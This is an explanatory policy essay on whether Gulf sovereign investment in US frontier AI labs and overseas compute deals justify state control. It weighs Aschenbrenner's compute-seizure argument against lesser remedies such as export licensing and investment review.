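# Foreign capital and overseas compute deals as grounds for state control of AI labs

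## AI labs, their foreign ties and what state control would mean

The American companies that build the most capable AI models raise money from funds owned by Gulf governments, plan to use data centres in the Gulf, and sell their services to foreign governments and companies. Some people conclude that the US government should take control of these companies, because private firms that depend on foreign states for money, data centres or revenue cannot be trusted with a technology that has military uses. Some opponents reply that narrower rules can deal with the foreign links. Others say that the links are worth having and that a government in control would keep most of them.

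A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable AI models. The most relevant here are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, Anthropic, which makes Claude, and xAI, which is now part of Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX. Compute means the chips and data centres used to train and run these models. The industry often measures it by the electric power it draws. One gigawatt is roughly the output of a nuclear power plant.

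Training is the long computation that produces a model's weights, a set of numbers. Anyone who copies the weights has the model. Running a model means using the finished weights to answer requests. This takes far less expertise than training, but the weights must still be stored on the machines that run the model. A foreign data centre that only runs models therefore holds something worth stealing, even if nobody there could train the next model.

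### The Gulf funds and companies

Seven names recur. Several are sovereign funds, meaning investment funds that a state owns or directs.

- Mubadala is a sovereign fund of Abu Dhabi, the largest of the United Arab Emirates (UAE).
- G42 is an Abu Dhabi AI and cloud computing company that Mubadala backs.
- MGX is an AI investment company that Mubadala and G42 founded in 2024. It owns shares in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI.
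- QIA, the Qatar Investment Authority, is Qatar's sovereign fund and has invested in Anthropic and xAI.
- PIF, the Public Investment Fund, is Saudi Arabia's sovereign fund.
- HUMAIN is a Saudi AI company that PIF backs. It invested in xAI shortly before the SpaceX merger and now holds SpaceX shares.
- SoftBank is a Japanese investment firm and a partner in OpenAI's data centre projects.

Semafor's *UAE ups pre-IPO stake in Anthropic* (2026) and Hancock's *The Gulf states are betting big on AI* (2026) report the shareholdings. Hancock also notes that PIF and Mubadala invested large sums in SoftBank's first Vision Fund, launched in 2017, so Gulf money can reach American technology companies through the Japanese firm as well as directly.

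Abu Dhabi's MGX, G42 and Mubadala have overlapping leadership. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser, chairs both MGX and G42, and executives of Mubadala and G42 sit on MGX's board, according to Semafor's *The playbook Abu Dhabi’s MGX uses to get exclusive investment opportunities*. When MGX buys shares in a lab and G42 builds it a data centre, the lab is dealing with the same government in both deals.

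### Why labs look abroad

The first reason is money. Semafor reported that Anthropic was spending at least $1.25 billion a month on compute by mid-2026. In May it raised $65 billion from investors including MGX, and said it would use the money to expand its computing capacity. Anthropic had earlier ruled out Gulf money on national security and moral grounds, then changed its mind. That reversal is decent evidence that labs are under strong pressure to raise capital, but it doesn't show what MGX received beyond its shares.

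The second reason is electricity, above all how soon a site can get it. Connecting a new power source to the US grid took an average of five years in 2023, up from less than two in the early 2000s. North American buyers wait more than two years on average for large transformers, which raise and lower voltage. In the UAE, officials can direct state-owned utilities to put AI sites first. These figures come from *The Compute Coalition*, a 2026 study by Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank.

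Their study also puts a price on waiting. They built a financial model of a hypothetical 100-megawatt AI data centre with a twelve-year life, placed it in each of ten countries, and changed one condition at a time. For a US site worth about $10 billion over its life, the losses were:

| Change | Loss in life-cycle value |
|---|---|
| One-year delay | about $550 million |
| Doubled electricity price | $441 million |
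| Loss of typical state tax incentives | $338 million |
| Three-month delay | about $178 million |
| Moderate tariff on servers | $172 million |

Delays are expensive because the chips earn so much. A facility of this size takes in nearly $200 million a month when it first reaches full capacity, and a late start postpones that income while some of the capital sits idle. A lab that uses the site for its own models also loses time it could have spent training the next one. Electricity usually costs less than a tenth of annual revenue, so a company should be willing to pay double for power if that gets the chips running a year earlier.

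In estimates by Phillips-Robins and colleagues, the Gulf's offer has only a small advantage. They estimate that going from project approval to running chips takes about 22 months in the UAE, 24 in the United States and 42 in Germany. They value the UAE site about 3.5 per cent above the American one, which is roughly the value an American project would lose from seven or eight months of delay. This baseline leaves out the 2026 war with Iran. If the war delays Emirati projects by six months and raises building and insurance costs, the UAE falls 1.7 per cent behind the United States. If the war drags on and the delay reaches a year, the gap grows to 7.8 per cent and the UAE drops to sixth place.

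The paper describes its conclusions as tentative, since much of the real data is proprietary, and Saudi Arabia is not among the ten countries. Still, given the numbers, it is hard to argue that labs must build in the Gulf. American developers can partly get around the grid by putting gas turbines on site. This can bring a project forward by a year or more, although the power costs more and the largest sites will probably need a grid connection eventually. The labs want both the American and the Gulf sites because their demand for compute is so large.

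Gulf governments are investing in AI because they want economies that do not depend on oil, and Saudi Arabia aims to get 12 per cent of its GDP from AI by the end of the decade, Hancock reports. They can offer cash, abundant energy and fast construction. Mogielnicki argued in *The Emergent Gulf Sovereign Wealth Fund-Global Tech Nexus* (2024) that their sovereign funds no longer seemed to be investing in technology only for financial returns and were working to turn their countries into technology hubs. If so, a Gulf fund's shares in a lab are part of a national plan, which makes the fund different from a pension manager seeking returns. That plan is not necessarily hostile to the United States.

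### Investor, host and customer

A foreign tie is a lab's link to a foreign state or firm that invests in it, hosts its data centres, or buys its services. People often conflate the three, although each gives the foreign party a different kind of leverage over the lab.

An investor's influence over a lab depends on the votes, board seats and access to information that come with the deal. The investor cannot take its money back once the lab has spent it, so any remaining leverage comes mostly from the lab's hope of raising more. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a government body, reviews foreign investments for national security risk.

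A host country has the machines on its soil, so it can tax the operator, inspect the site and insist on local partners. Its bargaining position is stronger once a company has sunk capital there. None of this automatically gives it control of the models, as Phillips-Robins and colleagues point out, and a copy running locally will fall behind unless the lab keeps updating it. A host could also seize the building. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that a government that did so could use the AI inside for its own ends but would not gain the ability to advance the frontier. He considers this a real danger, but a smaller one than China, which develops its own models. CSIS's *The United Arab Emirates’ AI Ambitions*, an early 2025 report from another Washington think tank, adds two risks: thieves may copy model weights from a poorly secured site,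 and outsiders may use the chips remotely without moving them. Before a company ships advanced American chips to a Gulf site, it needs an export licence, which is government permission that often carries conditions.

A foreign customer that pays to use a model ordinarily sends requests over a network and gets answers back, while the weights stay with the lab. The customer is largely the dependent party, because the lab or the US government can cut off its access. A very large customer could still sway a lab that needs its revenue, and any customer may use the model in ways the US government dislikes.

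OpenAI's projects show why foreign investment and overseas computing should be considered separately. The Emirati investor MGX was one of the first four equity funders of the Stargate Project, announced in January 2025 to build data centres in the United States. Stargate UAE, in which OpenAI is a partner, is a one-gigawatt cluster on a campus that G42 is developing in Abu Dhabi. A ban on foreign shareholders would not address the model weights in Abu Dhabi, and MGX could keep its investment in the American project under a ban on sending weights abroad.

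Foreign influence over a lab is different from foreign control. A foreign party has control if it can make a decision for the lab or forbid one. It has influence if it can make a decision less attractive, or if executives consider its reaction before they act. A fund with no voting rights may have influence over a lab that expects to need its money next year. A country that hosts compute may also have considerable influence. Phillips-Robins and colleagues think that a country or bloc with even a single-digit share of the world's compute could do real harm if it could credibly threaten to take that share offline. Evidence of influence is much easier to find than evidence of control, and an argument for state control that starts with evidence of foreign influence should not conclude that there is foreign control without further evidence.

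### Degrees of state control

State control means government power to direct a lab's main decisions about what it trains, what it releases, whom it serves and where its weights go. A lesser remedy limits or sets conditions on a foreign tie but leaves the lab in private hands. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* (2026) places government power over the labs on a continuum from mandatory reporting to seizure, and argues that decision-making power matters more than share ownership. The essay *Soft Nationalization* also separates ownership of frontier AI from control of it. The distinction is useful because some current proposals would give the government a lot of one and little of the other.

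The government can give a lab binding orders without owning any of it. Redwood Research's *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US* says the president can already use emergency economic powers to stop a lab moving funds, equipment or model weights abroad, and that this, unlike nationalisation, does not require Congress. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed in June 2026 that the government should be able to block a model that fails outside testing for cyber, biological and two other specified risks. An order that covers one foreign tie or one kind of risk is a lesser remedy than state control, but a standing power to give orders about releases, sites and customers would be state control, whoever held the shares. The United States has no settled general power of this kind. According to the Cairo Review, when the government secured a temporary restriction on access to Anthropic's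 Fable 5 model in June 2026, agencies, a cloud provider and the White House apparently improvised the procedure.

A golden share is a special share, usually of little financial value, that lets a government veto specified decisions, such as a sale of the company or a transfer of its assets abroad. How much control it gives the government depends on which decisions it covers.

Washington has talked most about taking minority stakes. The Trump administration has already taken stakes in Intel and IBM, Stan noted in June in *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* (2026). In July the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had discussed giving the government 5 per cent, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI may hand Trump a 5% stake* (2026). A stake of that size would give the government a share of the profits but very little say in how the company is run, unless it came with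 special rights. Senator Bernie Sanders's bill would claim 50 per cent of every "systemically important" AI company, but its stated goal is also financial, with annual payments planned for every American (Wu, *Scaling Sovereign Wealth*, 2026). Whether half the shares gave the government control would depend on the votes attached to them.

In a merged national project, the government brings frontier AI development into one programme under its direct control. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) examines such a project for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most mental tasks. It notes that the project would not require literal nationalisation, though the result could be similar. Private companies might continue as contractors and keep their shareholders. The most extreme form of control is full state ownership, by purchase or seizure.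 The Cairo Review expects this only after a crisis or after milder measures have failed, partly because a takeover would raise questions of compensation, intellectual property and constitutional law that would take a long time to settle.

These measures differ a good deal in what they would do to a foreign tie without any further decision:

| Measure | Investor | Host | Customer |
|---|---|---|---|
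| Binding order | Ends the tie if it compels a sale of the shares | Ends the tie if it bars use of the site | Ends the tie if it bars the sale |
| Golden share | Stays; the government may veto new investors | Stays; the government may veto new sites | Stays; a veto is possible if the terms cover contracts |
| Minority stake | Stays | Stays | Stays |
| Merged national project | Depends on whether private shareholders remain | Stays until the government moves the work | Stays until the government stops the sales |
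| Full ownership | Ends | Stays | Stays |

A minority government stake would do the least to reduce a lab's foreign ties. If OpenAI issued enough new shares to give the government 5 per cent, a foreign fund that held 2 per cent would end up with 1.9 per cent and the same rights as before. Full state ownership would remove foreign shareholders, but the government would take over the leases, the machines in Abu Dhabi and the contracts with foreign customers, and would have to decide whether to keep them. The government can probably already stop a private lab from sending its model weights to Abu Dhabi.

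## The case that foreign ties call for state control

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on safety research at OpenAI before starting an investment firm, warned in June 2024 against putting AI data centres in the Gulf. In his essay series *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner (2024) wrote that the industry had gone in a year from talking about $10 billion clusters to talking about trillion-dollar ones. A cluster is a large group of chips wired together to work on one model. In *Leopold Aschenbrenner*, an interview released the same day, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him why the clusters' location mattered.

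Aschenbrenner's answer depends on his forecast that AGI would arrive around 2027 and that AI systems would then do AI research themselves. He expected superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person, within a year or a few years of that. He thought a lead of a couple of years could then decide a war, and compared it to the first Gulf War, when the American-led coalition had weapons that he put 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's. If he is right, a site that a company plans today for its chatbot may be running something much more dangerous by the time it is finished. He asked whether anyone would have done the Manhattan Project in the UAE.

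A host government could steal the model weights, which he likened to getting a direct copy of the atomic bomb, and might pass them to China. It could also seize the chips. Even if it did neither, the ability to do so would give its rulers leverage over the technology.

He also doubted that a company could keep training at home and only run finished models abroad. He told Patel that the two kinds of computing are hard to tell apart. Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the results of attempting tasks, uses chips in much the same way as answering customers does. A company can also link separate sites later.

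### What 3 to 1 means

To show what a seizure could do, Aschenbrenner supposed that American companies put 25 per cent of their compute in Middle Eastern dictatorships and then lost it. They would then be ahead by 75 to 25, or 3 to 1.

Patel asked why the ratio should matter. If the danger starts when somebody has enough compute to automate AI research, the size of the American lead makes little difference once the host reaches that threshold. Aschenbrenner agreed that the host could do a great deal with the smaller share. If the Americans could run the equivalent of 100 million AI researchers, the host could run about 33 million, which might be enough to design new biological weapons. This reply assumes that the host has stolen the weights as well as the chips.

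He added that three times the compute isn't much of a lead, and his own growth figures bear this out. He put growth in the compute used to train the largest models at half an order of magnitude a year, which is a factor of about 3.2. At that rate the leading side adds a threefold advantage in about eleven months. The same sum for other shares gives:

| Share of compute seized | Ratio left | Lead, in months of growth |
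|---|---|---|
| 5 per cent | 19 to 1 | 31 |
| 10 per cent | 9 to 1 | 23 |
| 25 per cent | 3 to 1 | 11 |
| One third | 2 to 1 | 7 |

He thought better algorithms added another half an order of magnitude a year. If both gains are counted, each lead in the table shrinks to half as many months. Stolen research could wipe out a lead, since he thought being a few years ahead in algorithms was equivalent to having a cluster 10 to 100 times larger.

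A short lead worried him mainly because of its effect on safety. If its rival were years behind, the leading side could stop for six months in the middle of the most dangerous period to check that its systems were under control. It would not dare to stop if the rival were only three months behind.

Aschenbrenner supposed a 25 per cent share without estimating the real one, and the table shows how much the ratio depends on it. The 3 to 1 ratio also describes only the day of the seizure. If the American side kept growing at the same pace and the host could get no new chips, the ratio would pass 9 to 1 within a year. Aschenbrenner granted that the UAE is not competitive on its own, because it has no leading lab and money is hard to turn into progress. The example is most worrying if the host hands the weights to China, which can build large clusters itself, or if events move so fast that a few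 months decide the outcome.

### Aschenbrenner's own remedy

His remedy was to build the clusters in the United States or in allied democracies. He told Patel that America could find the power by burning more natural gas, if technology companies would drop their climate commitments, or by building solar, battery, nuclear and geothermal plants under much looser permitting rules. He thought a 10-gigawatt cluster on gas would be easy and a 100-gigawatt one feasible. Companies have since turned partly to gas. Dubach notes in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* that Meta ordered ten gas plants for its planned 7.5-gigawatt Hyperion site, although lead times for the largest turbines have reached six years.

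Aschenbrenner proposed that a small coalition of democracies develop AGI and share some of the benefits with a larger group of countries, including dictatorships. The UAE, for example, could run last-generation models and buy AI products. He saw some merit in the objection that Gulf states would take their money to China if they were shut out, and he proposed sharing the benefits partly to address it.

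A rule about where companies may build would be enough, without the government taking over a lab. He pointed out that export controls already restricted shipments of Nvidia's chips to the UAE.

He did also argue for a government project, but for other reasons. He did not think a chief executive or a nonprofit board should command something as powerful as a nuclear arsenal, and he trusted Congress, the courts and the military's duty to refuse unlawful orders more than he trusted corporate governance. He said good private security might stop ordinary industrial spying, but only a government could hold off the full effort of China's intelligence service. He feared that two or three companies racing each other would leave no time for safety, and he thought only a state could keep new weapons from upsetting nuclear deterrence. Much of this was prediction, and he told Patel that he had very mixed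 feelings about it. He expected the labs, the cloud companies and the government to form a joint venture, probably late and in a hurry.

All of these reasons for a government project would be about as strong if every Gulf fund sold its shares and every Gulf cluster moved to Texas. When Patel asked Aschenbrenner whether he would still want a government project if China were not close behind, Aschenbrenner talked about Russia, Iran and North Korea stealing the technology and did not mention who funds the labs.

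### The argument step by step

Anyone who wants to get from foreign ties to state control therefore has to supply the connecting steps. A strong version goes like this:

1. Frontier AI is becoming so important to military power that unreliable foreign states must not obtain it or gain a say in how it develops.
2. Foreign ties give some of those states a way to steal it, seize the machines that run it, or put pressure on the companies that make it.
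3. A private lab cannot bind itself to refuse dangerous ties, because competitors that accept them will overtake it.
4. Nothing short of state control can bind the lab either. Investment review, export licences and orders about single deals would leave too much of the danger in place.
5. A government in control would end the ties, or keep only the ones it could make safe.
6. State control would not bring dangers worse than the ones it removed.

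So the United States should take control of the frontier labs.

The argument depends most on steps 3 and 4, which say that a lab cannot bind itself and that only state control can bind it. Many people accept that AI matters militarily and that Gulf ties are risky but ask only for stricter licences, and Aschenbrenner's own advice on the Gulf was of this kind. The last two steps are about whether state control would work and what its drawbacks would be. They matter a lot, but a critic who can show that a lesser remedy would bind the labs doesn't need to address them.

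### Can a lab bind itself?

The argument that labs can't refuse foreign money on their own is that they face a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which each party does what is best for itself and all of them end up worse off. Suppose two labs dislike Gulf money, and each would prefer that neither took it than that both did. Each lab would gain a lead by taking the money if the other refused, and would fall behind by refusing if the other accepted, so both take it. A promise to refuse doesn't help much, because the board that made it can drop it once it becomes expensive.

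Anthropic's record is the best evidence for this case. In 2024 the company ruled out Saudi money in a funding round on national security grounds, according to CNBC reporting in NBC New York's *Middle Eastern funds are plowing billions of dollars into hottest AI startups*. Semafor later described this as ruling out all money from the region, but the refusal seems to have been narrower. The same CNBC report named Abu Dhabi's state fund Mubadala as already an investor in Anthropic.

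Oladimeji (2025), in *Anthropic to Seek Gulf state Investments*, reports that on 20 July 2025 Dario Amodei told staff, in a message that soon leaked, that Anthropic would change its policy and seek investment from the UAE and Qatar. Amodei estimated that the Middle East had $100 billion or more to invest and thought that staying at the frontier would be substantially harder without it. He accepted that this would enrich dictators. The Decoder's *Anthropic’s CEO admits compromising with authoritarian regimes to secure AI funding* compares the message with his earlier view that democracies must set the terms on which powerful AI enters the world.

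*Anthropic Opens Door to Gulf Investment* (Kurko, 2025) reports on a message in which Amodei tried to set a new limit by keeping the investments narrow and "purely financial", so that the investors would gain no leverage. But he doubted that the limit would last. A company that hopes for a fund's money in later rounds finds it harder to refuse the fund's other requests, and he worried that the largest sums might not be available without further concessions. He described a "race to the bottom" in which companies gained by getting ever closer to the Gulf. He wrote that Anthropic was stuck with the problem on its own because the industry had no common position.

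Abu Dhabi's MGX then joined Anthropic's $30 billion round in February 2026 and its $65 billion round in May. The Intercept's *Anthropic Says We Must Stop Authoritarian AI* (2026) says the Emirati stake was probably small and its influence limited. It also cites internet records suggesting that MGX and G42 had set up their systems so that staff could use Claude, which would make them customers too.

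This is good evidence that voluntary restraint gives way under competition. Amodei understood the danger, disliked the money, wrote down how it might corrupt his company's decisions, and took it anyway. Two funding rounds with the same investor within four months also fit the pattern he had said could create soft power, though that doesn't show MGX has used any. Amodei complained that the industry lacked a common position, which a single rule for every lab would supply.

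The evidence about OpenAI is older and more disputed. Aschenbrenner told Patel that OpenAI's leaders had once planned to fund and sell AGI by getting the US, Chinese and Russian governments to bid against each other. His account was hearsay. He said that he had heard it from several people, that it did not come from his own time at the company, and that he had not seen the memo about it. Al-Sibai's *Puppet Masters*, published on the technology site Futurism, repeated the claim but added no independent support because it was reporting on the same interview.

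Stronger support came in April 2026 from an investigation by The New Yorker. Page Hedley, then a policy adviser at OpenAI, had presented ways to avoid a global AI arms race. Greg Brockman, now the company's president, reportedly suggested instead that OpenAI could make money by playing world powers off against each other. According to Futurism's *Mutual AI Destruction*, the idea dated from 2017 and staff called it the "countries plan". According to PC Gamer's *OpenAI reportedly kicked around an 'insane' plan*, Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director at the time, called it a prisoner's dilemma in which every nation had to fund the company because not funding it became dangerous. The New Yorker said it had reviewed documents from the period, and that the plan was popular with executives, who dropped it only after employees talked about quitting.

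OpenAI calls this description ridiculous. It says people at most discussed high-level ideas for encouraging cooperation between nations, and that nobody took a bidding plan seriously. Clark now works for Anthropic, a competitor, so his account should be treated with some caution. Still, a named former official and documents from the time are much better evidence than Aschenbrenner had in 2024. It is fairly safe to conclude that OpenAI's leaders discussed something of the kind, though how serious they were is still disputed.

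Whichever version is right, the episode is weaker evidence for state control than it first appears. No bidding war took place because, according to The New Yorker, the staff stopped it, so in 2017 employees were able to restrain a private lab. An advocate of state control can answer that employees are losing that power. Aschenbrenner told Patel that lab employees had a lot of power in 2024 but would lose it as AI took over their work. OpenAI's need for money can also explain the idea, and that need has grown enormously since. Pleasing shareholders can't have been the motive, because OpenAI was still a nonprofit in 2017.

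### Can anything less than state control bind it?

Even if labs can't restrain themselves, someone else might restrain them. The usual way out of a prisoner's dilemma is a rule that applies to every player, such as a ban on certain investors or sites. If the ban covered all American labs, none would lose ground to another by obeying it. To defend step 4, an advocate of state control has to explain why such rules would fail, and there are a few ways to try.

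The most interesting argument builds on Amodei's worry about soft power. CFIUS reviews investments and export licences cover shipments, so officials have a transaction to examine. But there is no transaction to review when an executive softens a decision in the hope of investment next year, or when a lab delays a security measure because its host might object. On this view, the government has to control the decisions themselves, because those are what foreign influence affects. The argument's weakness is that a government could remove the hope of investment by barring the fund from all future rounds. It could also bar a lab from placing its best models where the host has power over them. Both measures would be harsh, but less drastic than state control.

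Another defence of state control is that if the government bars Gulf money, someone has to replace it, and a state that pays for the clusters will want to direct them. Aschenbrenner gave this idea some support when he told Patel that private companies could manage clusters costing hundreds of billions of dollars but that a trillion-dollar cluster would be closer to a national effort. Spending since then makes private funding look more plausible. Phillips-Robins and colleagues put the 2026 spending of America's biggest technology companies on compute at some $670 billion, about 2 per cent of US GDP. But that money belongs mostly to companies with large profits of their own, and a lab such as Anthropic or OpenAI has to raise its share from them or from other investors. Without Gulf funds, the labs might depend more on the big technology companies, which is a drawback but not a national security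 reason for state control.

An advocate can also argue that regulators won't enforce the rules because the officials who grant licences want the deals to happen. This has some merit. Kurko recounts that Musk, Altman and the head of Nvidia accompanied President Trump on his Middle East tour in May 2025. But if the government wants Gulf deals too much to police them, it is not obvious why it would turn them down once it ran the labs. Patel raised a similar concern with Aschenbrenner, arguing that a national project would give whoever was president control of the technology and that nationalisation would be hard to undo. He preferred to wait for better evidence of how fast AI would advance.

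Step 4 would be convincing if there were a case in which the government used its narrower powers firmly against every lab and a foreign state still got the weights or a say over how they were used. Anthropic's change of policy isn't such a case, because no rule barred the company from taking the money.

### Who is calling for nationalisation

Calls for nationalisation became much more common in 2026, but the best-known ones lead with domestic complaints, and none of those cites Gulf money or Gulf data centres as its main ground.

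- Berkman Klein Center's *Bernie Sanders’ AI sovereign wealth fund plan is good* (2026) describes the goals of Senator Bernie Sanders's plan for a half stake as democratic control and a public share of the returns.
- Jacobin's *The Case for Nationalizing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) starts from the claim that AI companies built their models out of everyone's work, so the public should own the result. It adds that if taxpayers have to bail the industry out, they should get the companies in return.
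- Jacobin's *Everybody Should Welcome Nationalizing AI* (2026) would go further than Senator Sanders, and its main ground is the damage that AI executives themselves predict for people's livelihoods.
- Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, argue that market incentives captured two labs whose founders had promised to put humanity first. This Sanders is Nathan Sanders, who with the security writer Bruce Schneier had earlier preferred publicly built AI models to the senator's plan.
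- In October the journalist Spencer Ackerman, in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, compared AI to a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs should not hold, and cited researchers' own estimates of the risk of human extinction.

Schneier and Nathan Sanders come closest to the argument from foreign ties. Their case could be extended to say that a lab that gives up its principles for investors may do so for foreign investors too. President Trump has talked about government stakes for a different reason, as a way for the public to share the wealth, while Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism* (2026) called this a demand for a cut. Opponents seem to be responding to much the same reasons. R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists safety, security, job protection and wealth-sharing, and foreign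 ties would fit only under security.

Foreign dependence is a prominent concern in *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report on what a national programme would need, but the report focuses on China. It warns of Chinese sabotage in the supply chain for data centres and of weak security at the labs. It also acknowledges that a national project built from today's components could bring hidden Chinese devices into government data centres, and that moving the supply chains home would take years. In that case, taking control of the labs would not end their dependence on foreign suppliers.

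The sharpest critics of Gulf investment haven't asked for a state takeover. The Intercept attacked Anthropic for warning against authoritarian AI while selling shares to Abu Dhabi. It quoted Matthew Tokson, a law professor at the University of Utah, who thought the company's stance looked more cynical than sincere. Tokson generally supports tighter export controls on chips to China.

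## Two cases for leaving the labs private

The specialists who have written in most detail about the Gulf deals mostly argue about export policy, and they assume that the labs will stay private. Some want Washington to set firm conditions on the deals, while others want more deals, sooner. Both positions imply a reason to reject state control, though neither group set out to answer a call for it.

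### Regulating the tie

A government can regulate a foreign deal without owning either party. It can bar a fund from buying shares, refuse a licence for chips, or allow a deal only if the foreign partner makes concessions. If the worry is about model weights stored in Abu Dhabi, a rule on storing weights there deals with it. A takeover would also give the government control over the lab's research, prices and dealings with ordinary customers, which have nothing to do with Abu Dhabi.

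Chavez (2025) gives a detailed plan of this kind in *U.S. AI Statecraft*, a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). The government would state openly who can get advanced chips, large computing sites and frontier models. Officials would consider how closely a country's interests match America's, what it plans to do with the technology, whether its institutions can enforce safeguards, and how big the site is. Close allies would get access by default, on basic conditions such as keeping out Chinese hardware. Countries with weaker oversight would get less access, and the United States would do more of the monitoring. If serious risks remained, the government would refuse access. The plan would work the same way regardless of who owned OpenAI.

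It also applies pressure where Washington has the most bargaining power. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2025), in *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule*, described that rule, a Biden-era limit on chip exports, as an attempt to balance control of the technology, promotion of American products, and leverage in deals with other countries. Much of that leverage comes from chips. Gulf states want Nvidia's processors, which the labs themselves must buy or rent, so taking over Anthropic would give the government very little to withhold from Abu Dhabi that it cannot withhold already.

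### Which companies a takeover would reach

A takeover of the labs would also miss many of the companies that have foreign ties. Of the four large Gulf projects that Chavez compared as they stood in October 2025, only one included a frontier lab.

| Project | Main American companies | Who runs the computing | Security terms beyond export law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft–G42, UAE | Microsoft | Microsoft | Agreement between the companies, text unpublished |
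| Stargate UAE | OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco | American companies (expected) | A US–UAE partnership, details unsettled |
| Amazon–HUMAIN, Saudi Arabia | Amazon | Amazon runs the cloud | None published |
| Nvidia–HUMAIN, Saudi Arabia | Nvidia | HUMAIN | None published |

If the government took over OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, three of these four projects would carry on as before. Chavez picked the four projects for their prominence and variety, so they are not a full count, but much of the Gulf's other money also goes to companies that aren't labs. NYU DRI's *How Gulf Region Sovereign Wealth Funds Are Building Jensen Huang's AI Layer* lists Kuwait's sovereign fund in an infrastructure partnership that hopes to invest up to $100 billion, led by BlackRock and Microsoft, and a $20 billion joint venture between a subsidiary of Qatar's QIA and the investment firm Brookfield. A takeover of every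 frontier lab would include Google's, which depends on its parent company's business far more than on any Gulf fund.

The mismatch matters less for model weights than for chips. The labs own the weights, so a government that controlled OpenAI could forbid Microsoft to run OpenAI's models in Abu Dhabi, which would make the site much less attractive to spies. The government could get the same result by giving an order to a private OpenAI. Neither measure would affect the first 18,000 advanced chips that Nvidia planned to deliver to HUMAIN, which expects to own and run them itself. To control those chips, the government would have to control Nvidia as well, and probably Microsoft and Amazon, which is a much bigger proposal than taking over three labs.

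### Can regulators keep up?

Supporters of state control can reply that commercial pressure creates new ties faster than officials can cut old ones. Chavez, who favours regulation, gives an example. A Gulf operator starts with 100,000 licensed chips, then adds a few thousand more, then some power and cooling, then another building on the same campus. Each step looks minor and seems to comply with the rules, so none triggers a new review of the whole site. The operator ends up with a much larger site than American officials approved. They can revoke a licence when they find out, but by then the damage may be done and the politics are difficult.

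Whether this reply works depends on what happens when the regulator does nothing. Under a licensing rule, chips can't leave the country until an official approves, so delay stops the deal. The companies announced Stargate UAE in May 2025, and *From Crude to Compute* (Soliman, 2025) reports that the first chip approvals came in October, as the UAE confirmed that it would invest in the United States in return. Some of the world's richest companies were in a hurry, and they still waited about five months. Commercial pressure has the advantage where a deal can go ahead unless someone objects, as in Chavez's example. A ceiling on the total number of chips at a site would remove much of that advantage.

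Events in 2026 are more awkward for advocates of regulation. On 10 July the Commerce Department loosened its controls on exports to the UAE, opening the way for the Emirati government to get AI chips without a licence (Hawkins 2026, *Commerce loosens export curbs on UAE, teeing up more high-tech sales*). Freifeld linked the change to the UAE's growing role in American strategy towards Iran and noted the sales it would bring to American companies (Reuters 2026, *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*). Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy thought it unclear what the United States got in return (2026, *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline*).

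In this case, the government chose to give up a check it had been using, without any company having evaded it. Later in the year, a scandal involving Nvidia led to new American rules against Chinese technology risks, but the Washington Institute's *The Gulf Is America's Next AI Security Test* found that significant loopholes remained in the Gulf. So the tools exist, but the case for regulation depends on a government willing to keep using them.

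### Encouraging the tie

Mohammed Soliman, of the Middle East Institute in Washington, thinks the United States should want more of these ties. Soliman argues that Gulf states will buy AI infrastructure from somebody. If they buy American, their data centres will depend on American rather than Chinese chips and cloud software, and their money and energy will help American companies build faster.

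The first claim has some support from interviews. An Emirati official told CSIS researchers visiting in late 2024 that Chinese technology was worse, but that the UAE had to get advanced technology from somewhere. A Microsoft representative said the Chinese company Huawei was exploiting Washington's slow licensing "to the extreme" to win the Emiratis back. Both men had an interest in faster licences. The UAE also paid some of the delegation's travel costs, though the researchers' conclusions were fairly cautious.

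Soliman adds that the United States has limited time to make itself hard to replace. In December 2025 China could not yet make and deploy enough advanced chips for a gigawatt-scale site abroad, but it might be able to in a few years. This is in some tension with the claim that the Gulf will buy from someone else. If only American companies can supply a site of that size, a refusal from Washington would leave the Gulf with smaller Chinese systems or a long wait. The United States therefore has a reason to ask for more in return for its chips while it can.

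Soliman expects the six Gulf monarchies to host 5 to 10 per cent of the new AI chips installed worldwide over the next decade, and counts this as extra capacity on America's side. The Carnegie researchers worried about a host with even a single-digit share of the world's compute. The two figures don't measure quite the same thing, since Soliman's covers only new chips, but the same chips could help or endanger the United States depending on how far it can rely on the host.

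Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy argued in *Foreign Policy* against moving American AI to the Middle East. Soliman answers that countries such as Canada, Norway and Australia will remain allies whether or not they get every data centre, while American influence in the Gulf could fade if China builds the data centres there. Soliman admits that chips are scarce, so each one sent to the Gulf may be one fewer for Europe. The plan would give Gulf funds a faster route through CFIUS, with conditions on who uses a site, who works there and where the equipment is located. The policy institute of General Catalyst, a venture capital firm, supported the work.

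People who hold this view have another reason to oppose state control. Winter-Levy and Tawil warn in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* (2026) that visible US government involvement may put off buyers in many countries. A foreign ministry nervous about relying on OpenAI would probably be more nervous if the US government ran the company.

### What Microsoft got from G42

Microsoft's deal with G42 is the best evidence that American supply can draw a Gulf company away from China. In April 2024 Microsoft announced that it would invest $1.5 billion in G42 for a minority stake and a board seat. Here an American company was buying into an Emirati one, the reverse of MGX's investments in the labs. G42's executives told the CSIS visitors that they had wanted a partnership rather than capital. G42 agreed to run its AI applications on Azure, Microsoft's cloud, and to move important parts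 of its infrastructure there, while the UAE kept effective control of the company.

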